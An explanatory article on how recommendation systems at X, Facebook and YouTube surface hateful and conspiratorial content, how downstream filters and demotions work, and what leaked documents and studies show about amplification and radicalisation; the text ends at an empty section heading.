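# Hateful and conspiratorial content in recommendation systems: filters, their tuning and the evidence on radicalisation

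## How recommendations are made and where a downstream filter acts

A recommendation system is software that selects the few posts, videos or groups a platform shows each person from far more than anyone could look through. Facebook's suggested groups, YouTube's column of next videos and the For You feeds on TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) are all recommendation systems. They learn mostly from engagement, the reactions a platform records, such as clicks, watch time, replies, shares and group joins. A system that learns this way can offer hateful or conspiratorial material to people who never searched for it. Company staff, academics and legislators have argued since the late 2010s over how often this happens and how it affects people.

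Platforms have mostly responded with downstream filters, which are rules or classifiers (programs that sort items into categories such as "spam" or "hate") that act on the recommendation model's output without changing what the model has learned. Following one request through a working system is the easiest way to see what such a filter can and cannot do.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code. Twitter released a first version in March 2023. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes that version as a sprawl of services with hundreds of hand-engineered features (signals defined by engineers). The company has since rebuilt the system around one large model. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the new code within a week and to do so again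 every four weeks, and the company announced the release on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The company published substantial updates on 15 May and 13 August. The code is in xai-org/x-algorithm, a public repository named after xAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok language models.

X (2026) describes its recommendation pipeline, the steps that turn a stock of posts into one person's feed, in the notes to the May version. The pipeline first loads the user's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main components, Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts, while Phoenix searches everything else. Phoenix converts the user, including their engagement history, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and converts every post into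 a list of the same length. It multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the results, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. The August code also contains SimClusters, an older Twitter method that groups accounts into communities by the followers they share.

A first round of filters removes duplicates, stale posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from accounts or contain words the user has blocked or muted. These filters do not check for hateful content.

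Scoring comes next. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, reads the user's engagement history and estimates for each remaining post how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions. The May notes name fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. The model looks at each candidate in isolation from the others, so a post's prediction does not depend on its competitors. The pipeline then combines the predictions:

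Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X kept the numerical weights to itself until August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the values in the August configuration, of which these matter most here:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, or quote | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
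| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. Many readers of the code missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a large weight to influence the total at all. The published weights may also soon be out of date, because platforms adjust them often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made this point about the 2023 release, when Twitter had already changed the published file once.

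After calculating the sum, the pipeline makes a few fixed adjustments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, describes them in order. If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the pipeline compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all posts with a better balance. Each further post by the same author counts for less. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score.

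The pipeline then sorts the posts, selects the top 50 and passes them to the visibility filter, which is the downstream filter. It reads the safety labels that other programs have attached to each post, then shows the post, puts it behind a warning or drops it. X needs only 35 posts for the feed but selects 15 extra because it expects the filter to drop some.

### Why the ranking model cannot do the filter's work

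A model that already predicts reports and blocks still needs a separate safety filter. An example with X's weights and invented probabilities shows why. In it, a post alleges that a secret cabal runs the schools, and the system scores the post for two readers who don't follow its author.

For the first reader, who is sympathetic, the model predicts a 6% chance of a like on the cabal post, 3% of a reply, 0.4% of a copied link and 0.002% of a report. The score is 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.005, or about 0.255, and the discount for unfollowed accounts lowers it to 0.19. A friend's holiday photograph, with a 12% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.05% of a copied link, scores 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.12. The cabal post ranks higher even though the reader is half as likely to like it.

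The second reader finds such posts repellent. There is a 0.2% chance that they will like the post, a 3% chance that they will reply angrily, a 0.1% chance that they will copy the link and a 0.2% chance that they will report it. The positive terms add up to 0.171 and the report term is −0.468, so the post scores −0.297 and ranks at the bottom.

The negative weights therefore shield people who would object to the post, but do almost nothing to keep it from people who would welcome it. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to users who behave like the person who reacted. Even many reports from people who behave differently from a sympathiser may not lower the post in the sympathiser's feed, unless they also trigger moderation elsewhere. To keep hateful posts away from the people most receptive to them, a platform needs a judgement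 that does not come from predicted engagement.

X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its recommendation system. This may well be accurate for the part of the model that estimates relevance. But the visibility filter is still a separate step with written rules, and the weights and discounts also remain.

The rules also differ by audience. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 visibility checks that no longer apply when the user follows the author. This is because engineers tune some classifiers for high recall (the share of all unwanted items that a filter catches), which produces more false positives (acceptable items that the filter wrongly blocks or demotes). A false positive does the user little harm when the post is from a stranger, but it withholds something the user asked for when the post is from someone they chose to follow.

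### What X disclosed in August and what it withheld

Social Media Today reported that X described the August release as the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You feed, and paired it with a trial tool that lets some users download the labels on their posts and accounts. The release included much more than the January version, which researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) had judged of little use for understanding how the platform works. Besides the weights, X published the code of the visibility filter, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the programs that train and run Phoenix. The list of safety labels, now also public, covers spam, malicious links, sexual and violent imagery, abuse, incitement to hatred, violent speech, breaches of the civic integrity rules and impersonation. One label, named "for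 emergency use only", puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed.

Three omissions from X's published code limit what outsiders can learn about its handling of hateful content. X did not publish the trained weights of the production version of Phoenix, so nobody outside the company can compute what a given user would see. It supplies a small two-layer demonstration model instead, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) notes that X's documentation describes the production model as larger without giving its size. X also withheld the prompts, the written instructions that tell its language-model classifiers what to look for, because, according to a comment in the code, publishing them would make the system easier to game. Several severity cutoffs have the placeholder 9.99 instead of their real values, according to *What's missing* (2026),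 an anonymous guide to the repository. Readers of the code can establish that a label for hatred exists and where in the pipeline it takes effect, but not what wording earns the label or how confident the classifier has to be.

The prompts would show an outsider only part of how X's safety system reaches a decision, because handwritten rules apply before and after the language model's verdict. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026) traced one part of the system, the program that looks for coordinated spam in replies. The program skips any thread whose first author has fewer than 1,000 followers. After the language model has flagged suspect replies, three fixed checks can overturn the finding; one of them discards it if the model flagged only a single post. A confirmed finding sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label. Government accounts and accounts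 with a high internal reputation score are exempt from the label, but in some cases the code still sets the score to zero. Such an account could therefore lose reach without X's new tool showing a label. Only X knows how often this happens, and the evidence concerns spam, not hate, but it shows that engineers have to set many small policy rules by hand in the layer after the model.

### How overlapping audiences connect ordinary groups to extreme ones

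The pipeline described so far can link ordinary users to an extreme community because audiences overlap, even if nobody wants extremist material to spread. A small invented example is enough to produce such a link.

A platform has 1,000,000 users. A parenting group on it has 10,000 members. A conspiracy group has 500 members, and 200 of them also belong to the parenting group. A cooking group has 100,000 members, 1,500 of them parents from the parenting group. The system has to decide which group to suggest to the parents, and it uses a common measure of association:

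Ratio = (share of parenting-group members who belong to the other group) ÷ (share of all users who belong to it)

The conspiracy group includes 200 of 10,000 parents (2%) and 500 of 1,000,000 users (0.05%), a ratio of 40. The cooking group includes 15% of the parents and 10% of users, a ratio of 1.5. A system that ranks by this ratio recommends the conspiracy group to the parents first, even though more than seven times as many of them belong to the cooking group.

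The designer had a sensible reason for choosing the ratio, which is meant to find what is distinctive about parents. Ranking by plain membership would put cooking first, but it would also recommend the same few enormous groups to everyone on the platform. If membership of the two groups were unrelated, about five parents would belong to the conspiracy group. Because 200 do, the association is real and not a fluke of small numbers, but the system has no information about what kind of association it is.

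Recommending the group on the basis of this ratio then raises the ratio. Suppose the platform shows the conspiracy group to the remaining 9,800 parents and 1% of them join. The group now has 598 members, 298 of them parents, and the ratio rises from 40 to almost 50. The next round of data includes the effect of the previous recommendations, and the system cannot separate these joins from the ones people would have made unprompted.

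Real systems use more than a ratio of memberships to make predictions. A model like Phoenix estimates what one person will do from that person's own history, so it may never recommend the conspiracy group to most of the parents and instead recommend it to those whose behaviour resembles that of the 200. Fewer people then see the group, and they are the most likely to respond. The predictions still depend on overlapping audiences, because posts and accounts that attract the same people end up with similar embeddings, whatever they are about.

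A small, very active minority adds to the effect, because models train on recorded actions and very active people supply more of them. If each of the 200 shared members reacts to twenty posts a day in the parenting group, and each of the other 9,800 reacts to one, then 2% of the members produce 4,000 of the 13,800 daily reactions, or 29%. A model that learned from those reactions without correcting for who produced them would estimate what parents respond to by giving the conspiracy group's members about fourteen times as much weight as their share of the membership warrants.

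The content itself makes a third contribution. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, published a note on moderation, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, in which he discussed borderline content, meaning material that comes close to breaking a platform's rules without doing so. He wrote that, according to the company's research, people on average engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. This held for both revealing photographs and offensive posts that fell short of the definition of hate speech. It also held wherever Facebook drew the line, so a stricter rule would only move the peak in engagement to whatever was still allowed. Zuckerberg's remedy was to keep the rule where it was and reduce a post's distribution the closer it came to breaking it.

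This is a company's summary of its own unpublished research, and the accompanying graph was a sketch without numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, the admission ran against Facebook's interest, and it fits the scoring formula. When the weights are positive, a post's score rises with its predicted reactions, so a ranking system will favour borderline posts until someone adds a term or a filter that counteracts this.

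### What a filter blocks and what it leaves in place

If the platform notices the suggestion and puts the conspiracy group on a blocklist, the filter removes the group from every set of recommendations before anyone sees it, and parents get the cooking group instead. Putting the filter at the end of the pipeline makes sense because it works at once, needs no retraining, and can be switched off if blocking the group turns out to be a mistake.

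The filter does not change the association that produced the suggestion. The 200 parents are still on the platform, and in a trained model the similarity between parenting content and conspiracy content remains in the embeddings. Suppose the group's members open a new group under a harmless name and 250 people join, 100 of them from the parenting group. The new group then includes 1% of the parenting group and 0.025% of all users, so the ratio is again 40. Because the new group is not on the blocklist, the system offers it to parents just as it offered the old one.

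X's pipeline has a component that can lift a fresh post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed, to help new authors find an audience. A banned author who returns under another name would meet the published thresholds as easily as a real beginner, and so could get the same boost.

A classifier that reads a group's text can recognise a renamed group that a blocklist would miss, as long as its members keep using words the classifier has learned to detect. When members change their vocabulary, engineers have to retrain the classifier or move its threshold, and each adjustment trades missed cases against false positives. Engineers can instead intervene earlier in the pipeline, for instance by leaving the group out of the training data or changing what the model learns to predict. This changes the association the model learns, but it also alters recommendations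 for everyone, in ways that are harder to foresee than the effect of deleting one item from a list.

However a platform detects an item, it can either remove or demote it. Removal deletes the item for everyone, including followers and people with a direct link. Demotion leaves the item on the platform but reduces how widely the system distributes it. The milder form of demotion lowers the item's rank. A post that loses half its score appears less often, though one with very high predicted engagement may still reach the top. The stronger form, exclusion from recommendation, stops the system from offering the item to people who have not chosen its source, however high its score. X treats posts with certain labels this way. Followers still see these posts but other users are no longer shown them, so an author can keep a regular audience while the flow of new readers suddenly stops.

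A filter that excludes the conspiracy group from recommendations stops the system from suggesting it to new people. It doesn't remove the group's 500 existing members or stop them from inviting friends.

### Exposure, consumption and change of belief

When the platform shows the conspiracy group to 9,800 parents, it has exposed them to it. Exposure is the easiest thing to measure because a researcher only has to record what the system offers. It counts as amplification only when it exceeds what a stated baseline would have given. If a ranked feed shows a post to 1,500 people and a chronological feed would have shown it to 1,000, ranking has amplified the post by half. Compared with the same ranking without its safety filter, reaching 1,500 people might be a reduction, so a claim that an algorithm amplifies hatred has no definite meaning until the baseline is known.

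Of the 9,800 parents, 98 join the group, which counts as consumption. Some of the 98 might have found the group anyway, through a friend or a search. If 30 would have done so, the recommendation accounts for the other 68. The best-known number in this field comes from an internal Facebook finding that recommendation tools led to 64% of joins to extremist groups. That figure is based on the route by which people joined, and does not estimate how many would have joined by another route.

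It is harder still to establish how joining affects the 98 parents. Several may have held the group's beliefs for years, and a few may have joined to argue or to laugh. Radicalisation is a lasting move towards extremist beliefs or support for violence, so seeing extremist material or belonging to a group that posts it is not enough to count. To detect radicalisation, a researcher would need to know what the parents believed before joining and some time after, and compare them with similar parents who never received the suggestion. Few studies come near that design, and those that do have mostly measured milder outcomes. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), for example, reports a field experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which the outcome was a shift towards more conservative opinions.

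## Facebook's group recommendations, 2016 to 2021

Facebook's groups are the real counterpart of the parenting and conspiracy groups in the invented example. People join these forums, often on the company's suggestion, and most of what outsiders know about those suggestions comes from leaked documents. The Wall Street Journal described some of these documents in 2020. The following year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, shared a much larger set, the Facebook Papers. It contained more than 1,300 documents, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues' *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a directory of the ones that the news site Gizmodo has published.

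### The 2016 presentation and the 64% figure

The earliest of these documents to become widely known is a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Racist, conspiracy-minded and pro-Russian posts filled these groups, and a few hyperactive members had disproportionate influence. Most of the groups were private or secret. Lee wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", chiefly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Other employees told the reporters that the problem was not limited to Germany.

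The 64% figure for extremist groups is hard to interpret without the share of all group joins that came from recommendations, which Horwitz and Seetharaman do not give. If that share was also 64%, the system gave extremist groups no special help. If it was 40%, extremist groups depended on recommendations 1.6 times as much as groups in general, so the system favoured extremist groups. Facebook had reason to worry in both cases, since its own software was bringing these groups most of their members.

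As with the 98 parents, some of the 640 joins would have happened anyway. If half would have, switching off the recommendations would have reduced the total by 32%, not 64%. Facebook could have measured this by withholding group suggestions from a random sample of users and counting the groups they joined, but Horwitz and Seetharaman mention no such experiment. The figure may also be too low, because if a recommendation led someone into a mildly extreme group and a member there invited them to a worse one, the second join would count as an invitation.

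Lee counted joins, so one person who accepts ten suggestions adds ten to the total. Later accounts often report the finding as if it counted people, for instance that 64% of those who joined extremist groups did so because of Facebook.

### Proposals that Facebook weakened or rejected

During 2017 and 2018, a Facebook task force called Common Ground worked on remedies for polarisation, while new Integrity Teams worked on fake news, spam and fake accounts. Common Ground's ideas included suggesting a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across, which would have changed the recommendations themselves instead of filtering them afterwards. The team warned that its proposals might lower engagement, called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that Facebook would have to "take a moral stance". Facebook later disbanded the team.

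Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system before leading the Integrity Team for Facebook's news feed, championed a proposal called Sparing Sharing. His team wanted to reduce the spread of posts that the most active users disproportionately favoured. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence on Facebook's ranking than someone who reacted to 15. The heaviest users were also much more partisan than average, and some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that the accounts were run by bots or by people working in shifts. The proposal would have addressed the problem of the 200 parents who produce 29% of a group's reactions.

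Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, and other executives objected. According to people who heard the discussion, Kaplan asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became very active users to sell cookies. Kaplan told the reporters that he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Mark Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the measure but cut its weight by 80%. He also asked the team not to bring him something like that again, according to people briefed on the meeting.

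Kaplan reasonably worried about false positives, because enthusiasm alone does not distinguish a scout troop from a bot. Cutting the weight did not distinguish them either, and it restored most of the lost reach to both. Cameron and colleagues list a leaked document titled *Depreciating Sparing Sharing*. If "depreciating" is a slip for "deprecating", the engineers' term for retiring a feature, Facebook may later have considered dropping even the weakened version.

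Executives also worried about political balance. The Integrity Teams had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so even a measure against clickbait headlines reduced the reach of conservative material more. Facebook was already facing accusations of bias against conservatives. Uribe replied that the effect was reversed in other countries. An unequal effect does not prove a rule is biased, since the behaviour it targets may be more common on one side, but it made each rule hard for the company to defend. Kaplan also called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic", according to people familiar with his comments.

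Each significant change needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments, a process staff called "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped to set it up, defended it as a check on engineers who might let their own politics influence the platform. The policy team's objections ended work on a system for classifying extremely polarised content, and the process also stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more heavily than other clickbait.

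Facebook did not answer the reporters' questions about what it had done in response to Lee's presentation. A spokeswoman said the company had "learned a lot since 2016", had built a strong integrity team and had tightened its policies. Kaplan said he and other executives had approved some of the changes, and that he had tried to make the vetting of the rest rigorous. After the article appeared, Facebook said it had fixed the recommendation problems, according to *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021).

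### The "Carol Smith" test

In April 2019 Facebook redesigned its app around groups. Zuckerberg told the Wall Street Journal that the company had spent six months making sure it did so responsibly, and that its algorithms should not promote groups devoted to unfounded conspiracies. He said, "If people really seek it out on their own, fine."

That July a Facebook researcher opened a test account posing as "Carol Smith", a 41-year-old conservative mother in North Carolina. The account first followed a few verified or high-quality conservative pages, including those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump, according to Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*, which draws on a complaint that Haugen filed with the US financial regulator. Facebook's page recommendations moved towards polarising content within one day and included conspiracy content within two. In less than a week Facebook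 recommended QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly at war with a ring of child-abusing elites.

Carol's account engaged only with content that Facebook recommended, as did two other test accounts, CBS News reported. A liberal American account, "Karen Jones", began receiving memes mocking the Republican senator Mitch McConnell within days, and the feed of an account in India filled with violent images related to the border conflict with Pakistan. Facebook concluded in a memo, quoted in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Facebook staffers fault own products*, that Carol's account, built up mainly through recommendations, had become "quite troubling" in "an extremely short amount of time".

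The test showed that Facebook's system could lead a new user from mainstream conservative pages to QAnon within a week, without a search or an invitation from a friend, and that the filters in place in July 2019 did not prevent it. A single account cannot show how often this happened. Real people ignore most suggestions and have friends whose posts also influence what they see, whereas a new account that accepts recommendations gives the system little else to learn from. If reaching a conspiracy group took three suggestions, and a user had a 5% chance of accepting each, one user in 8,000 would reach it, or 12,500 people among 100 million users. The real acceptance rates are unknown, and would be higher among people who already found the material attractive. Some reports called Carol "radicalised", but the word does not fit an account with no person behind it, because such an account has no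 beliefs to change.

Facebook replied that this was "a study of a hypothetical user" and that it had since restricted its group recommendations, according to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021). The use of a hypothetical user is a fair reason to doubt any estimate of how many real users went the same way, but not to doubt that the system made the recommendations. Staff had taken the result seriously. An employee who left in late 2020 wrote that the company had known for more than a year how quickly its recommendations could lead people to conspiracy groups, and had hesitated to filter out groups such as QAnon.

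### From blocking single groups to suspending a category

By February 2020 Facebook was filtering individual groups out of its recommendations. Zuckerberg said that month that the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarising. In August it extended restrictions to QAnon. Fortune (2020) reported that the journalist Kevin Roose had warned that the groups might reorganise under other labels, and Facebook acknowledged that such movements "evolve quickly".

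An internal presentation from the same month, which Horwitz obtained, showed that this filter could do little about groups that were already large. Facebook's researchers had examined the 100 most active American "civic" groups, the company's term for groups about politics and related issues. They judged about 70% unfit to recommend because of hate, misinformation, bullying or harassment. One group of 58,000 members contained "enthusiastic calls for violence every day". "Financially motivated Albanians" ran another, which they passed off as a club of Trump supporters. Posts from the ten largest sources among these groups received 93 million views in a week.

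Such groups also grew through invitations. Facebook let members send them in bulk and showed previews of a group's posts in the feeds of people who had been invited but had not joined. According to an internal report quoted by Vice, one QAnon supporter sent more than 377,000 invitations in under five months, or about 2,500 a day. Administrators taught members how to get around the automated filters, for example by putting the most offensive material in comments instead of posts.

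The researchers asked for measures to slow the groups' growth until staff could deal with violations. The public-policy team was reluctant to act against prominent conservative groups, and other managers asked how the restrictions would affect growth. Integrity staff began sending senior executives daily examples of obvious violations that Facebook's systems had missed.

Before the November election the company stopped recommending political and civic groups altogether. It also stopped the previews, limited each person to 100 invitations a day and froze comment threads that repeatedly set off its filters for hate and violence. Zuckerberg told Congress about the suspension under oath in October. Facebook meant these measures to be temporary, like the demotions it applied to the news feed at the time.

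By suspending recommendations for all political groups, Facebook avoided deciding which ones were hateful. But it also stopped recommending harmless groups, such as local party branches, to people who might have liked them. The company also had to rely on a different classifier to identify political groups.

The suspension could not stop people from recruiting each other. Horwitz found that a group called "Stop the Steal", which organised protests against the election result, gained 361,000 members in less than 24 hours without any promotion from Facebook's algorithms. Facebook removed it on 5 November. The case shows that such a group can spread without being recommended at the time. Years of earlier recommendations may have helped to bring together the audience that joined so quickly, but nobody has measured this.

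Facebook relaxed some of its restrictions on groups when the violence it had feared did not occur in the days after the election. According to an internal report quoted by Vice, it had rolled back the limit of 100 invitations because of a "significant regression on Group growth". The limit would have held the QAnon supporter to about 15,000 invitations instead of 377,000, but it also reduced group growth, which other teams at Facebook wanted to increase.

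After Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook restored the emergency measures and made the suspension permanent. It also cancelled plans to resume recommending health groups and stopped recommending any group during its first 21 days. This waiting period partly addresses the problem of banned groups returning under other names, since it applies to every new group automatically. By the end of January, Facebook had also removed 40 of the 100 groups in the August presentation and imposed daily limits on invitations.

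### What The Markup's panel received

Facebook does not publish which groups it recommends to whom. The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, collected a sample of recommendations through Citizen Browser, a national panel of paid users whose browsers automatically sent it copies of what Facebook showed them. On 19 January, The Markup reported that 12 of the 100 groups most often recommended to more than 1,900 panellists in December 2020 were political, although the suspension was supposedly in force at the time.

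Almost a quarter of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most to the panel's 508 Trump voters were political, including half of the top ten. Among the panel's 1,214 Biden voters the share was 15%, with none in the top ten. Facebook recommended no political groups to the 115 panellists who had not voted. Friends' membership explained few of these recommendations, since only 1.4% of the political groups recommended to Trump voters, and 2.4% of those recommended to Biden voters, contained one of the panellist's friends. That fits a system that recommends groups based on similar behaviour or overlapping audiences, though The Markup could not establish how Facebook chose them.

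Most of these groups were political but not extremist, such as one for fans of the comedy programme *Last Week Tonight*. But a post in a Rudy Giuliani group called for Georgia's governor and secretary of state to be hanged, and the administrator of "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024" had posted an event named "#StormTheCapitol" for the group's 58,000 members. Facebook had suggested the Owens group to 19% of the panel's Trump voters. These percentages are enough to prove that the suspension had failed, but they don't represent all American users, because the panel was older, whiter and better educated than the country and had proportionally fewer Trump voters.

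### Why the filter let political groups through

Facebook began investigating the day the article appeared. It publicly blamed "technical issues" in a letter to Senator Ed Markey on 10 February. The work logs that Haugen leaked are more specific, and The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) describes two faults that made each other worse.

The first was a delay in refreshing recommendations. Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but it stored recommendations in advance on its servers and on people's phones and computers, and in some cases refreshed them only every 24 to 48 hours. A newly listed group could therefore still be recommended for up to two days.

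If the list had been stable, this delay would have let each group through only once. But Facebook's classifier looked only at what members had posted or viewed in the previous seven days. If a politician's fan club spent a week on Christmas greetings, it would drop off the list and Facebook could recommend it again. When its members went back to politics, the group would return to the list and the delay would start again. Staff recorded a "12% churn" in the list, and this turnover accounted for almost 90% of the views of political recommendations that Facebook counted in its investigation.

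Jane Lytvynenko, a researcher at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, told The Markup that Facebook may have kept the window short to avoid excluding too many groups. With a longer window, the classifier would have kept a neighbourhood group out of the recommendations for months after its members argued about an election. Facebook could have made it harder for a group to leave the list than to enter it, for instance by requiring several weeks without political discussion, but this would have produced more false positives. The Markup avoided the problem in its own count by reading each group's name, description, rules and, where it could, recent posts, so it still counted a politician's fan club as political after a week without political discussion.

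By 25 January an employee had declared the problem "mitigated", and both the panel's data and Facebook's own showed that political recommendations had almost disappeared.

Political groups returned to Facebook's recommendations. Between 1 February and 1 June 2021, just under a third of the panel, by then 2,315 people, received at least one recommendation for a political group, according to The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups*. Facebook had recommended more than 460,000 groups to the panel, too many to read, so The Markup searched their names for keywords. These included the names of the president, the vice-president, every serving member of Congress, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and the words "Democrat" and "Republican". Staff then removed false matches by hand, such as groups about the singer Al Green, who shares his name with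 a congressman.

This method misses any political group without one of those words in its name, so the third is almost certainly an undercount. It also cannot be compared with the December result, which came from reading the groups. The Markup repeated that reading only for the 100 most recommended groups and found one political group, down from twelve. Facebook's repairs had removed most of the widely recommended political groups but left many that each reached only a few people.

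Facebook replied that it had suggested over 75% of the groups in question to only one panellist each, and that together they made up 0.2% of all the groups recommended to the panel. Both this figure and The Markup's can be right, because 0.2% of 460,000 is about 920 groups, or two for every five panellists, which is easily enough for a third of them to have received at least one. Facebook's figure is the share of recommended groups that its filter should have caught, while The Markup's is the share of panellists who were shown any such group. The second is much higher because each panellist saw hundreds of suggestions. Neither figure measures how many panellists joined the groups.

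In a memo preparing staff for further press reports, Facebook argued that American polarisation began to rise decades before social media, and that polarisation has fallen in several countries where many people use social media. This is evidence against Facebook being the chief cause of national polarisation, but it has little bearing on whether the company's suggestions led particular people into extremist groups, which can happen while a country grows less divided. The company kept the suspension in place and told reporters in October 2021 that it still did not recommend political groups, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

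## YouTube's filter for borderline videos

YouTube tried to judge videos individually, whereas Facebook ended up leaving every political group out of its suggestions. On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could "misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were videos promoting phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, claiming the earth is flat, or making blatantly false claims about historic events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content.

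YouTube had used classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011, and it began demoting sensational tabloid videos in 2015. Filtering borderline videos in 2019 was harder, because someone had to judge whether a video's claims were true.

### From evaluators' answers to fewer recommendations

Evaluators outside the company first rate a selection of videos using public guidelines. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, up to nine people assess each video, and medical doctors advise on videos about specific treatments.

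In 2021, YouTube described the questions its evaluators answer about videos. Evaluators judge how authoritative a video is by considering whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise its subject requires, the reputations of the speaker and the channel, and whether it is satire. They judge whether it is borderline by considering whether it is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube combines the answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation.

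YouTube uses these ratings to train a classifier that predicts how evaluators would judge videos they haven't seen. It runs the classifier on every video on the site and demotes those labelled borderline. Demoted videos stay on YouTube, where people can find them through search, and the system may still recommend them to the channel's subscribers.

YouTube has not disclosed how strong the demotion is. "Reduce" and "demote", the words it uses most, could mean a lower rank or complete exclusion. Its accounts also differ on where in the pipeline the judgement takes effect. In 2019 it wrote that evaluators help to train the systems that generate recommendations, which suggests a change to the recommendation model. In 2021 it wrote that it can overrule signals such as clicks and watch time because of its responsibility to society, which sounds more like a filter applied after the model.

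### What the 70% figure measures

In August 2019 a YouTube spokesperson said that views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States (Tubefilter, 2019). By December YouTube had made more than 30 changes and put the average fall at 70%.

The 70% figure covers only watch time in the United States that came from "non-subscribed recommendations", meaning recommendations of channels the viewer does not subscribe to. It excludes viewing through search, subscriptions and links on other sites. YouTube compared the average for 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level in January, when it first took action.

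Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline video in January, 40 of them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. A 70% fall would reduce those 40 hours to 12. If the other 60 hours stayed the same, total viewing would fall by 28%, to 72 hours. YouTube has not published the real share of borderline viewing that came from these recommendations.

YouTube has also not explained how it identified the borderline videos it counted. If it used the same classifier that demotes them, it would have neither demoted nor counted any video the classifier missed. YouTube reported no comparison group of viewers without the filter, so the figure could reflect the 30 changes, a change in what people wanted to watch, or both.

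YouTube extended the filter to the United Kingdom in August 2019, and to Ireland, South Africa and other English-language markets by December. By then it had also begun work on it in Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. The filter reached every market in March 2021. YouTube reports that watch time from recommendations of borderline content fell in other countries too, but gives no percentage.

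Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, objected to the reliance on American results and offered some evidence from elsewhere in *YouTube Regrets* (2021). It asked volunteers to install a tool for reporting videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, they reported 17.5 of every 10,000 videos watched in countries where English is not the main language, against 11.0 in English-speaking ones. A filter that arrived later and worked less well in other languages could explain this difference. But people who install such a tool are not typical viewers, and Mozilla let them decide what counted as a regret, so the reports cover much more than borderline content.

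YouTube's later target is harder to interpret than the 70%. In 2021 YouTube said it aimed to keep views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of all views on the site, or fewer than 5,000 in every million. It also said this consumption was already "significantly below 1%", but did not say what total the percentage referred to. Tubefilter (2022) interpreted it as a share of the views that borderline videos receive. On that interpretation, if borderline videos received 8,000 of the million views, fewer than 80 would come from recommendations.

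Tubefilter's reading is probably wrong, because YouTube also wrote in 2021 that borderline content gets "most" of its views from sources other than non-subscribed recommendations, and "most" is an odd way to describe more than 99%. If the 0.5% is a share of all views on YouTube, the target was not very demanding, since the company had already said in December 2019 that borderline content from all sources made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched. Even a small percentage is a lot of viewing, though. Mozilla puts watch time from recommendations at 700 million hours a day, and 0.5% of that is 3.5 million hours.

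### Conspiracy recommendations before and after the filter

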